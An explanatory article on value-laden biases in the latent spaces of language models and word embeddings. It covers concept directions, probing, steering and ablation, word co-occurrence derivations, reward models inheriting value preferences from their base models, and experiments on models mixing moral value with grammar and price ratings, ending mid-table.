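# Value-laden biases in the concept spaces of machine learning models, and how shifts in them change decisions

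## What is a concept space, and when is a bias in it value-laden?

A concept space, or latent space, is the space in which a machine learning model represents its inputs. The model converts each word, image or record into a vector, a list of numbers that are the coordinates of a point in this space. Similar inputs tend to have points that are close together. Many concepts, such as gender, political leaning or moral wrongness, correspond at least roughly to directions in the space. Moving a point along one of these directions makes the model process the input as more female, more conservative or more morally wrong.

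These directions are not always independent. In some models, the direction for a social group points partly toward the direction for "good", or a sentence about a cruel act gets a lower grammar score. A value-laden bias is a systematic link between a concept and an evaluation, or a ranking of values, that departs from a stated standard. These links matter because the model computes its answers from these vectors, so a shift along one direction can change a decision about something else. Researchers first studied these biases in word embeddings, which programs such as word2vec learned from text in the 2010s and which give each word one fixed vector. Most current work is on large language models, which compute a new vector for each word based on its context.

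### From text to vectors

Nearly all large language models are transformers, neural networks that consist of a stack of similar layers. The text first splits into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token receives a starting vector, its embedding. Every layer then makes two additions to the vector x of each token, which Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, write in essence as follows:

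x′ = x + attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, a matrix turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token.

Both steps add to x without replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the embedding plus everything the layers so far have added, and each addition stays unless a later layer cancels it. The stream has a few hundred dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta used in many experiments on this subject, has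 4,096. The vector for a given token at a given layer is called an activation.

Elhage and colleagues also note that rotating the whole stream, together with the matrices that read from it and write to it, would not change the model's output. The seventeenth number in an activation therefore need not mean anything by itself. A direction, which combines many of the numbers, is a more promising place to look for a concept.

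### Finding a direction and measuring along it

The simplest way to find a concept direction is to subtract one average from another. To find a direction for moral value, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, ran a model on 48 sentences about morally good acts (such as smuggling clean water into a war zone) and 48 about bad ones (such as setting off a nuclear device to cause a tsunami). At each layer, they averaged the activations for each set and took the difference. This cancels whatever the two sets have in common and leaves the moral contrast, along with any other difference between the sets. Cho and colleagues concede, for example, that descriptions of moral wrongs are also negative in tone. As a check, they compared positions along the direction with human ratings of 464 moral scenarios from earlier studies, and the two agreed. The direction did not track unrelated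 attributes such as the size of animals.

In *Persona Perspectives*, Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee (2026) built 33 semantic axes from words instead of sentences. A semantic axis is a concept direction with two named poles, such as good–bad or feminine–masculine. They computed each axis by averaging ten differences between the activations of opposed words.

For example, suppose activations have only two dimensions. Two sentences about good acts have the activations (5, 5) and (3, 5), with mean (4, 5). Two sentences about bad acts have the activations (0, 2) and (2, 0), with mean (1, 1). Subtracting the bad mean from the good mean gives (3, 4). Dividing this by its length, √(3² + 4²) = 5, gives the good–bad direction, the unit vector v = (0.6, 0.8).

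The projection of an activation x on v, written x·v, is how far x lies along the direction v. For x = (3, 2), it is 3 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.4. A probe is a simple classifier trained to detect a concept from activations. A linear probe compares a weighted sum of the activation's numbers with a threshold. The simplest one here would use v as its weights and 3.9 as its threshold, halfway between the projections of the two means. It would label (3, 2) "bad" because 3.4 is slightly below the threshold.

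A social group can also have a direction in this space. If descriptions of people from town A average (4, 2) and descriptions of people from town B average (2, 2), the difference is (2, 0), and scaling it to length one gives the group direction u = (1, 0). Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions point the same way, from 1 (the same) through 0 (a right angle) to −1 (opposite). It is the dot product u·v divided by both lengths, which is 0.6 here.

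| Point | Activation | Projection on good–bad | Probe's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the good acts | (4, 5) | 6.4 | good |
| Mean of the bad acts | (1, 1) | 1.4 | bad |
| Average person from town A | (4, 2) | 4.0 | good |
| Average person from town B | (2, 2) | 2.8 | bad |

The average person from A falls on the good side of the threshold and the average person from B on the bad side, even though the descriptions of the townspeople contain nothing about their conduct. This results from the angle between the two directions and where the threshold happens to be.

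The cosine needed to suggest that two concepts are related depends on the number of dimensions. A model probably represents far more concepts than it has dimensions, so its concept directions can't all be at right angles to each other, only close to it, as *How to track your tangent space* (2026) explains. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. A cosine of 0.02 between the directions for a group and "good" is therefore no evidence that the model associates them, but a cosine of 0.4 needs an explanation.

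Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a cosine also depends on how each dimension is scaled. In the example, suppose the second number of every activation doubled and the weights that later steps apply to it halved. The output would stay the same, but the difference between good and bad acts would become (3, 8), and its cosine with the group direction would drop from 0.6 to 0.35. Yao and colleagues treat a mean-difference direction and a probe as different mathematical objects for the same reason, because a rescaling that stretches one shrinks the other. The rescalings they examine most closely are inside the attention mechanism and don't change the residual stream, so the objection is weaker for cosines measured there.

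In real models, researchers usually fit a probe's weights to labelled examples, and with little data the weights can be unstable. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a direction estimated separately on each half of a small sample. The two estimates had a cosine of 0.82 when calculated as mean differences, but only 0.29 when fitted by a form of regression.

### The linear representation hypothesis and its limits

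This arithmetic assumes that concepts correspond to directions, an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. Early evidence for it came from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong form, in which models represent all features of their inputs as directions, from a weak form, in which they represent some features that way. Counterexamples have refuted the strong form, while the weak form is hard to test because hardly any finding could refute it. Lee and colleagues argue that such a claim is testable only if it specifies the model, layer, concept and data.

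Their survey illustrates how much the choice of concept matters. Researchers trained a small model on records of the board game Othello and then tried to read the board from its activations. Linear probes for black versus white stones were only 62 to 75% accurate, while probes for "my stone" versus "your stone" reached 99%.

The weak form is fairly well supported for the concepts that matter to value-laden bias. The survey lists linear representations of gender, sentiment, truthfulness and the liberal–conservative contrast in various models. *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models* (Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2026) compared how well linear probes and small neural networks detect gender, ethnicity and other identities, across eleven model families and eight datasets. The linear probes usually did at least as well. The clearest exception was Jigsaw, the largest of the hate-speech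 datasets, where the neural networks did better with almost every model family.

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations. Whether the model uses it is a separate matter, and testing that requires an intervention while the model runs. Two are standard. Steering adds a multiple of a concept direction to the activation:

x → x + αv

Ablation removes the component along the direction:

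x → x − (x·v)v

In both formulas, v has length one, and α sets the steering strength. Kozlowski and colleagues set α to a third of the activation's length. Steering is often applied at a single layer, whereas Yu and colleagues apply ablation at every layer and every token so that no later step can restore what an earlier one removed. If either intervention changes the output in the way we would expect from the concept, the direction plays a causal role.

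In the two-dimensional example, steering (3, 2) by one unit along the *group* direction gives (4, 2). The projection on good–bad rises from 3.4 to 4.0, and the probe's label flips to "good". Ablating the good–bad direction from (3, 2) gives (0.96, −0.72), whose projection on good–bad is zero. Because the two directions overlap, the ablation also removes part of the *group* component, and the first number, which separates the towns, falls from 3 to 0.96.

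The main limit of the hypothesis is that some concepts do not fit on a line. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, two fairly small language models, arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, which need two dimensions. It also found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles for calendar arithmetic. Other concepts lie on more complicated curves. For example, work reviewed in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) found that several models represent whole numbers on a helix.

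It is less clear what the space between the points on such a curve represents. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that moving activations along curves for colour and temperature changed the model's answers smoothly. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found a different result for the circle of weekdays. As activations were steered around the ring at an early layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the model's behaviour barely changed near each day and then jumped. The stretches between days represented neither time of day nor uncertainty between two days. On this evidence, the ring is seven separate states arranged in a circle, and a smooth curve drawn through measured points may pass through regions the model never uses.

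Even a concept with two plain poles, such as truth, can occupy several directions. Yu and colleagues looked for perpendicular directions that each encoded the difference between true and false statements, then ablated random mixtures of them. With five directions in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B, the ablations turned every correct answer into a wrong one. In Google's much smaller Gemma 2 2B, they did this to 27% of correct answers with five directions and 100% with one. If moral value or gender has a similar structure in some models, a method that removes one direction will leave the others in place.

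### Three kinds of value-laden bias

The most familiar kind of value-laden bias associates a social group with a good or bad trait. The standard example is GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Abid and colleagues found that prompts containing the word "Muslim" tended to produce violent language, as *Measuring Stereotype and Deviation Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts. This bias is in the model's output, and its counterpart inside a model is an association between vectors. Researchers had already looked for such associations in word embeddings when *Interpreting Social Respect* (Pittl and Mitchell, 2019) related the activations of language-analysing networks to concepts such as "respectful" and "abusive", and to group concepts such as "gay", "straight", "male" and "female".

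Another kind of bias mixes one type of value with another. People know that a sentence can be grammatical and still describe something terrible. But when Qwen2.5 7B rated grammar from −10 to +10, it gave −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, and 9.29 to one about spending retirement savings on clean water for villages. Cho and colleagues call this value entanglement. It need not involve any social group, so a test for stereotypes alone would miss it.

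The remaining kind is a ranking of values, or a political slant. A model might put loyalty above fairness whenever they conflict, or associate one political camp with "good". Kozlowski and colleagues measured such a political association in Llama 3.1 8B. When the prompt specified no viewpoint, the liberal–conservative and good–bad axes were nearly at right angles. When the model was prompted to respond as a liberal Democrat, "liberal" aligned with "good" at a cosine of 0.39, and when it was prompted to respond as a conservative Republican, "conservative" aligned with "good" at 0.47. A slant can also appear without such a prompt. *Mapping and Influencing the Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2024) describes the default positions of models at the time as left-libertarian.

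These kinds of bias can overlap. Under the conservative prompt, "masculine" also leaned toward "good", with a cosine of 0.11. This associates a group with a trait and is also part of a political outlook.

### Bias relative to what?

In statistics, "bias" has a narrower meaning, which is an estimator's expected value minus the true value. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025) tentatively traces this usage to the statistician Ronald Fisher. A kitchen scale that reads 20 grams too high on average is biased in this sense, but its error doesn't reflect anyone's values.

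In *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, Danks and London (2017) argue that debates about algorithms mix several meanings of "bias". They propose treating bias as deviation from a standard and naming the standard each time. The same thing can then be biased by one standard and unbiased by another. For example, they quote American figures in which women made up 7.8% of aerospace engineers. A model that associates the occupation with men and women in those proportions has no statistical bias relative to the workforce, but it may well be biased relative to a moral standard about who ought to have access to the profession. Conversely, a developer can deliberately skew the training data away from the facts so that the system meets a moral standard.

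Philosophers disagree about whether calling something a bias is a criticism. *Varieties of Bias* (Johnson, 2024) describes two accounts. On the functional account, a bias is whatever settles a conclusion when the evidence leaves several open, like the visual system's assumption that light comes from above, and it can be harmless or even necessary. On the philosopher Thomas Kelly's account, a bias is a systematic departure from a genuine norm. Kelly also allows a second, non-pejorative sense of the word, which *Comments on Kelly* (Berker, 2025) argues against positing. The dispute matters less once the norm is explicit, because both accounts need one to judge whether an association is bad. Kelly's requires that judgment before the association can be called a bias, while the functional account allows it to be made afterward.

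Some norms are easier to identify than others. Cho and colleagues used human ratings to establish a norm for how morality and grammar are related. They averaged 41 ratings per sentence and found almost no correlation between the human scores for the two qualities (0.05). The model's correlation of 0.46 clearly departs from that norm. A panel could not settle how close "conservative" should be to "good" in the same way, because the answer would depend on who was on the panel. *Justice After Identity* (2026) argues that every charge of bias invokes some conception of justice, and which conception should govern a concept space remains an open question.

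## How does training put value-laden biases into the space?

Models learn most of the links between concepts from text. Words that people often use together get related vectors, whether they are "snow" and "winter" or "nurse" and "she". For word embeddings, the relation between text and vectors is simple enough to derive. Language models are more complicated, and two other factors also affect their biases. Training makes them represent some concepts much more strongly than others, and later training on human preferences starts from whatever they have already learned.

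### From word counts to directions

Word2vec learned from pairs of nearby words. It gave every word two vectors, one for when the word was in focus (w) and one for when it appeared in another word's context (c). Training raised the dot product w·c for pairs that occurred in the text and lowered it for random pairs, with k random pairs for each real one.

Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, worked out where w·c ends up. Suppose that a pair occurs n times in the text and that we expect it m times among the random pairs. The part of the training objective that depends on this pair is

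n log σ(w·c) + m log σ(−w·c)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) converts a score into the probability that the pair is real. At the maximum the derivative is zero, so n σ(−w·c) = m σ(w·c). Since σ(x)/σ(−x) = e^x, it follows that w·c = log(n/m). The random pairs reflect only how common each word is, so m is k times the count we would expect by chance, and

w·c = log [P(w, c) / (P(w) P(c))] − log k

The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information of the two words. It is zero when they occur together as often as they would by chance, and positive when they occur together more often.

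To get a gender direction, subtract the context vector for "he" from the one for "she". The terms log k and P(w) cancel, which leaves

w·(she − he) = log [P(w | she) / P(w | he)]

Here P(w | she) is the share of w among the words near "she". If "nurse" makes up 4 in 10,000 of the words near "she" and 1 in 10,000 of the words near "he", the ratio is 4 and the product is log 4, or 1.39. A word with the same share near both gets 0, and a word whose share is four times as large near "he" gets −1.39. Because the formula compares shares, the result doesn't depend on how often the text mentions women. Even in a corpus that used "he" nine times as often as "she", "nurse" would get 0 if it had the same share near each.

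The same subtraction works for evaluations. Taking the word vectors for "she" and "he" and the context vectors for "good" and "bad" gives

(she − he)·(good − bad) = log [N(she, good) N(he, bad) / (N(she, bad) N(he, good))]

where N is the number of times two words occur near each other. Suppose "she" occurs 300 times near "good" and 100 times near "bad", while "he" occurs 200 times near each. The ratio is 3, the product is 1.10, and the gender direction leans toward "good". So four counts are enough to produce the kind of overlap that made the average person from town A look better than the average person from town B. The counts register proximity and nothing about what a sentence asserts. "He isn't bad" adds to the count for "he" and "bad" just as "he is bad" does.

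### When the space exaggerates the text

The derivation assumes that the vectors have enough dimensions for every product to reach its best value independently. Real embeddings have a few hundred dimensions, while the vocabulary Levy and Goldberg took from Wikipedia had 189,533 words. The products therefore can't all reach their best values, and errors on frequent pairs raise the training loss more than errors on rare ones.

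Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, measured how this compromise affects the gender associations of words. They showed that if the context vectors are scaled copies of the word vectors, a word's projection on the difference between two word vectors is proportional to the same log ratio. They used this to calculate how gendered each word should be, given the text of Wikipedia, and compared the result with how gendered the word is in the trained embedding. Negative numbers indicate a female association and positive numbers a male one.

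| Word or group | Expected from the text | In the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| nurse | −0.190 | −1.047 |
| housekeeper | −0.132 | −0.927 |
| queen | −0.365 | −0.826 |
| doctor | −0.135 | −0.059 |
| architect | −0.063 | 0.162 |
| 68 stereotyped words, average size | 0.253 | 0.450 |
| 200 neutral words, average size | 0.125 | 0.119 |

The embedding exaggerated the gender of stereotyped words and left neutral words about as they were. The expected values depend on two constants that Ethayarajh and colleagues had to estimate, but a poor estimate should have shifted the neutral words too. They attribute the exaggeration to the fact that two words can end up close because they share many neighbours, even if they seldom occur together. "Nurse" is then near "woman" partly because both appear with many of the same words. The embedding can also reverse a word's gender association, as it did with "architect",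 which leaned slightly female in the text but male in the embedding.

*Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) cites earlier findings that image models trained on gender-biased datasets showed more gender bias than the datasets did. The paper uses influence functions to trace a bias in word embeddings to its source. These functions estimate how a model's parameters would change if one piece of the training data changed.

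### What carries over to language models

The derivation for word2vec doesn't apply directly to a language model, because a language model's vectors depend on context and its training objective involves much more than pairs of words. But counts of how often pairs of words occur together still predict a surprising amount of the geometry of its vectors.

The clearest case is the circle of months. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, 2026) found that how often two months occur together in text depends mainly on the interval between them. They derived from this that the vectors for the months must form a loop, and the predicted loop matched both word embeddings and a language model's activations. Korchinski and colleagues had earlier explained the "king" and "queen" analogy similarly, by attributes such as gender that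 influence which words occur together.

Editing the training text may not be enough to remove a bias. In one experiment, Karkada and colleagues deleted every sentence in which two months occurred together, trained word embeddings on the rest, and found that the months still formed a loop. Many other words vary with the time of year, and the months' relations to those words were enough to restore the pattern. If gender works like this, deleting every sentence that mentions both "nurse" and "she" would leave much of the link in place, because "nurse" would still share neighbours with other words that lean female. Karkada and colleagues didn't test gender, but if shared neighbours matter this much, we would expect the exaggeration that Ethayarajh and colleagues found.

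How often words occur together also affects which distinctions get the largest directions. In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) noted that words closer together in a hierarchy of concepts occur together more often, as "tree" does with "plant" compared with "organism". They proved that, under this condition, the directions with the most variation separate broad categories and those with less variation separate finer ones. The model needs no special mechanism for hierarchies to produce this arrangement. In word2vec and in the output vectors of Gemma 2B, one of the largest directions split animals from plants, and smaller ones split birds from fish and flowers from trees.

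Nava and Wyart studied nouns for kinds of things, so applying their findings to values is conjecture. If "good" includes "morally good" and "well made" in the way that "organism" includes "animal" and "plant", a model would represent the broad contrast between good and bad with a large direction and the differences between kinds of goodness with smaller ones. That would be one reason to expect moral and other value to mix in base models, which have learned to predict text but have not been trained on human preferences.

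The amount of text matters as well as its pattern. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) examined factual relations, such as between a country and its capital. For each relation, they estimated a linear map from the activation of the subject ("France") to the activation that produces the object ("Paris"). They then used the map to edit a subject's activation and checked whether the model's answer changed as intended, for instance from Miles Davis playing the trumpet to him playing the guitar.

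These edits succeeded more often when the subjects and objects had occurred together more often in the training text (a correlation of 0.82). The success rate exceeded 90% once the average pair had occurred together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo-1B. All three models have public training text. In the OLMo models, this pattern held both early and late in training. Rare relations could lack a linear form even when the model gave the right answers. OLMo-7B named a star's constellation correctly 84% of the time, but edits worked in only 44% of cases, and stars and their constellations had occurred together about 21 times on average.

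This suggests that a stereotype repeated thousands of times in the training text is more likely to have a clear linear direction than one that appears a few dozen times. A method that looks only for linear directions could then miss the rarer stereotype even though the model had learned it. The evidence is indirect, because Merullo and colleagues deliberately left stereotypes out. They note that models associate "pilot" with men, but that "pilot" doesn't map to "man" the way "France" maps to "Paris", which makes the relevant occurrences harder to count. The link between counts and value-laden directions is therefore only inferred for language models, although it has been derived for word2vec under certain assumptions.

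### Why some directions are larger than others

Even if two concepts are equally useful to a model, it may represent one much more strongly. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) demonstrated this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*. They trained a small network to compute two features of 32 binary inputs. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four others was odd. The features were independent, each had its own output, and the network learned to compute both perfectly on new data.

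The researchers then measured how much of the variance, or overall variation between activations, each feature explained in the layer just before the output. According to the summary in *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the easy feature explained more than 50% and the hard one about 5%. This gap arose partly because the network learned the easy feature first. When the researchers taught it the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but didn't close. The rest of the gap is largely because a network can compute a complicated feature in several ways, which spreads the feature over more directions.

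Frequency had a similar effect. Features present in 10% of the examples explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%, again with perfect accuracy on both. In transformers, features that came earlier in the output also tended to explain more variance.

These tendencies have exceptions. ResNets, a type of image network, represented an object's shape more strongly than its colour, even though colour was easier and the network learned it sooner. The advantage of easy features also disappeared in some small networks trained with Adam, a common training algorithm, while units were randomly switched off. Because the experiments used artificial tasks, they show that a large gap can arise between equally useful features, but not how large it is for gender or morality in a commercial language model.

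The size of a direction is a poor guide to its importance. Suppose an easy feature moves activations by 5 units in either direction along one axis, and a hard feature moves them by 1 unit along another. The variances are 25 and 1, so the easy feature accounts for 96% of the total. But if the next layer multiplies the first number by 0.2 and the second by 1, each feature contributes plus or minus 1 to the output, and they matter equally. The hard feature is also easier to reverse, because that takes a shift of slightly more than 1 unit rather than more than 5. Similarly, when Lampinen and colleagues steered their networks, it took smaller shifts to flip the answer about the hard feature than about the easy one.

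Many tools for examining a concept space rank directions by variance. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the perpendicular directions along which the points vary most. In one of the networks, keeping the top two of these directions preserved the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four. Sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many rarely active parts, could have a similar weakness because their training favors reconstructing whatever varies most. An audit with such tools would readily find a direction for gender, which English marks with pronouns in almost every paragraph about a person, but it could overlook a bias against a group that the training text seldom mentions, even if that bias determines the model's decision in some cases.

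A strongly represented feature can also gain influence when developers reuse the model. The researchers trained new classifiers on their networks' activations to predict labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mostly on the easy one. A classifier trained this way on past promotions could rely on gender even when a more complicated measure of performance would have predicted the promotions equally well.

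### Reward models keep values from the models they start from

After pretraining a language model on text, developers usually train it further on human preferences. Many use a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. They build the reward model from an existing language model and train it on pairs of answers, so that the preferred answer in each pair gets the higher score. Ideally, the scores would depend only on the preferences in this data.

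Christian, Kirk and colleagues found in 2025 that a reward model's value biases depend partly on the language model it is built on. They had ten leading reward models score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Whether a model was built on Llama or Gemma accounted for more than a quarter of the variance between the models' rankings. One developer had used the same preference data to train a reward model on each. The Gemma-based model scored variants of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model favored variants of "Freedom".

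To find out whether this was a general difference in values, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, 2026) used two dictionaries compiled by psychologists. One lists words for agency, meaning individual achievement ("success", "freedom", "ability"), and communion, meaning relationships with others ("love", "family", "friendship"). The other covers the moral concerns of authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. They recorded how ten reward models, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, ranked these words as answers to 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

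For the best thing, the Llama group ranked agency words higher than the Gemma group did, and the Gemma group ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, both differences reversed. The groups differed by about four tenths of a standard deviation (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43). The reversal rules out the possibility that each group scores certain words highly whatever the question.

The moral dictionary gave less consistent results. In prompts about the best thing, the Llama group ranked words for authority and fairness higher than the Gemma group did, while the Gemma group ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. This difference clearly reversed in prompts about the worst thing only for care. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same group ranked the words higher under both kinds of prompt, so the difference may reflect how readily the models produce those words more than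 how they value them.

Both groups of reward models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, but the difference was smaller in the Llama group. That group had on average 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words, while the Gemma group had 5 communion words and no agency words.

Christian and colleagues then looked for the same split in the language models before any reward training, by comparing the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to the words as answers. The split appeared in both the instruction-tuned versions and the base models, so it began in pretraining.

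### Reading the difference between two models as a reward

They also found a way to search for differences without choosing a dictionary first. Preference training usually penalises a model for moving far from where it started. With scaling constants left out, the best solution under such a penalty is

p_new(y) = p_start(y) × e^(r(y)) / Z

where p_start(y) and p_new(y) are the probabilities of answer y before and after training, r(y) is its reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

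r(y) = log [p_new(y) / p_start(y)] + a constant

This formula fits any two models that assign probabilities to the same answers, so we can treat Llama as if it had been trained from Gemma and ask what reward would have produced the change. If Gemma gives "Freedom" a probability of 5% and Llama gives it 20%, the implied reward is log 4, or 1.39. The same arithmetic gave "nurse" its position between "she" and "he".

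The raw log ratio can be large even for tokens that both models almost never produce. If one model gives a nonsense token a probability of one in a billion and the other gives it one in a million, the log ratio is 6.9. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied each log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. With this weighting, "freedom" in the earlier example would score 0.17, and the nonsense token about 0.000003. To test the measure, they trained a version of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and the measure recovered all ten.

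When they applied the search to the real models, using the question about the greatest thing ever, "Freedom" scored highest of 85,517 tokens. "Love" was second from the bottom, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, which ranged from 1 to 70 billion parameters, and the gap mostly grew with model size. Because no one selected these two words for the search, their positions suggest that agency and communion are among the largest differences between the families, at least for this question.

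The formula also explains why a bias from pretraining can enter the final model twice. Suppose the starting model makes "Freedom" four times as likely as "Love". A reward model that scores them equally leaves the ratio at 4. If the reward model has inherited the same bias and scores "Freedom" 0.5 higher, the ratio becomes 4 × e^0.5, or about 6.6.

### How much preference data removes the difference?

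Publicly used reward models differ in many ways besides their starting point. To isolate the effect of the starting point, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same settings and data for both. They used either about 77,000 preference pairs from one dataset or between 13,000 and 106,000 from another. In the runs on the first dataset, they examined the models every 1,000 training steps.

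The gap between the Llama and Gemma models was widest at the start of training and narrowed over the first four checkpoints. It stabilised about a third of the way through training, without closing. The amount of data affected the gap much more than its source did. It took roughly 100,000 pairs to bring the models together.

This figure isn't a general threshold. A third reward model, built on Qwen2.5 3B, favoured communion even more than the Gemma one, and its distance from the Llama model did not shrink during training, even after more than 100,000 pairs. Two reward models from other developers, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. Their training method was designed to preserve each original model's ability to generate text, and it may have preserved the model's values too.

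These experiments measure scores and probabilities for mostly one-word answers, so they don't show how the models store the inherited preference. It could be a link between a direction for agency and one for "good", like the links Kozlowski and colleagues measured for political views, or it could arise in the last step, where the model converts activations into scores for tokens. Christian and colleagues call for work on the internal mechanism. The results also don't identify what in pretraining caused the split, because Llama and Gemma differ in their pretraining text, design and training procedure.

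Whether the split is a bias depends on the standard. The experiments don show how highly people would rank "freedom" and "love", so we can't tell which family is closer to human opinion. But a reward model is supposed to represent the preferences in its data, and by that standard any influence of the starting model is a bias.

### Trade-offs between honesty and kindness

In separate experiments, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in language models trained on preferences. Their paper, *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, used a task from research on politeness in which someone has baked a cake and asks how it tasted. The person answering has privately rated the cake from one to five stars and chooses one of eight replies, made from four descriptions and their negations. People who want to be both informative and kind about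 a one-star cake tend to choose something like "not amazing".

A formal model of this behaviour assigns each reply u a total utility:

U(u) = a × information(u) + b × kindness(u) + c × impression(u)

Information is how well the reply conveys the true rating, and kindness is how good it makes the listener feel. Impression is how well the reply conveys the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project. Replies with higher utility are more likely. One can estimate the weights a, b and c from a language model's choices, and these weights describe how it trades off the values.

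Murthy and colleagues did this throughout preference training for eight combinations of starting model, dataset and algorithm. The starting models were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The datasets were UltraFeedback, which emphasises truthfulness and following instructions, and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which emphasises helpfulness and harmlessness. The algorithms were DPO, which trains on the preference pairs directly, and PPO, which uses a reward model.

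The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. As one would expect, the models put more weight on information after training on UltraFeedback and more on kindness after training on HH-RLHF. But the difference between the starting models persisted. Qwen put more weight on information than Llama did, and less on the impression it gave, whichever dataset and algorithm the researchers used.

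In one partial exception, PPO brought all four combinations of model and dataset to about the same balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to project, roughly 0.7 on a scale where 1 is purely informative. Under DPO, Qwen moved almost to 1 while Llama stayed lower. So a training method can make models similar on one measure of their values while they still differ on others.

The persistent differences can't be attributed to pretraining alone, because both models had been instruction-tuned by their developers before the experiment. Each run was also short, with one pass through the preferred answers and one through the preference data. Longer training might have moved the models further, although most of the movement came early.

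## Do models keep moral value apart from other judgements?

Value entanglement is the mixing of different kinds of value in a model's representations. It differs from favouring one value over another, since a model that puts more weight on kindness than on honesty may still represent them separately. Cho and colleagues tested for entanglement with three kinds of value that people easily tell apart, namely the moral goodness of an act, the grammatical correctness of a sentence and the price of an object. They treated each as a scale on which any sentence or object has a position. In many models, moral value influenced the ratings of grammar and price, while ratings of morality stayed accurate. *Value as semantics* (2023), an earlier workshop paper by Leshinskaya and Aleksandr Chakroff, took the same approach to moral value and hedonic value, or pleasantness.

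### Separating morality from grammar and price

The experiment started with 17 acts, ranging from donating a kidney to a stranger to attacking a crowded venue. For the first set of 68 sentences, Cho and colleagues wrote four versions of each act with the same meaning but a growing number of grammatical errors. For the second set of 68, they wrote each act four times, each time with a background object at a different price level. The kidney donor, for example, notices a nurse's wristwatch, which is a $25 Casio, a $450 Seiko, a $7,500 Omega or an even more expensive Patek Philippe. Every act appears at every level of grammar or price, so an act's morality can't be used to predict the sentence's grammar or the object's price.

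One group of 67 people rated the first set for morality and another group of 67 rated it for grammar. Each person saw half of the sentences. On a scale from −10 to 10, "I sold counterfeit cancer medication to desperate patients" averaged −8.14 for morality and 8.21 for grammar. A version with at least four errors averaged −9.20 for morality and −7.45 for grammar. The near-zero human correlation of 0.05 mentioned earlier comes from these ratings.

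People didn't rate the second set, which uses the retail price as its standard, so we don't know whether their price estimates would be equally unaffected by morality. They too might underestimate the price of a clock next to fake medicine. A model that does this is wrong about the price, but the experiment doesn't show that it differs from people.

### Which models mix them?

Cho and colleagues gave each model ten random sentences at a time, asked it to rate them on one quality, and repeated this 100 times. The table shows the correlations for some of the models. If a model's ratings kept the qualities separate and reflected the prices accurately, the first two correlations would be near 0 and the last near 1.

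| Model | Weights | Grammar ratings and morality | Price ratings and morality | Price ratings and real price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | open | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | open | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3 32B | open | 0.04 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | open | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 3 27B | open | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | open | 0.39 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Kimi K2.5 | open | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.87 |
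| GPT-OSS 120B | open | 0.07 | −0.03 | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5 | closed | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | closed | 0.09 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
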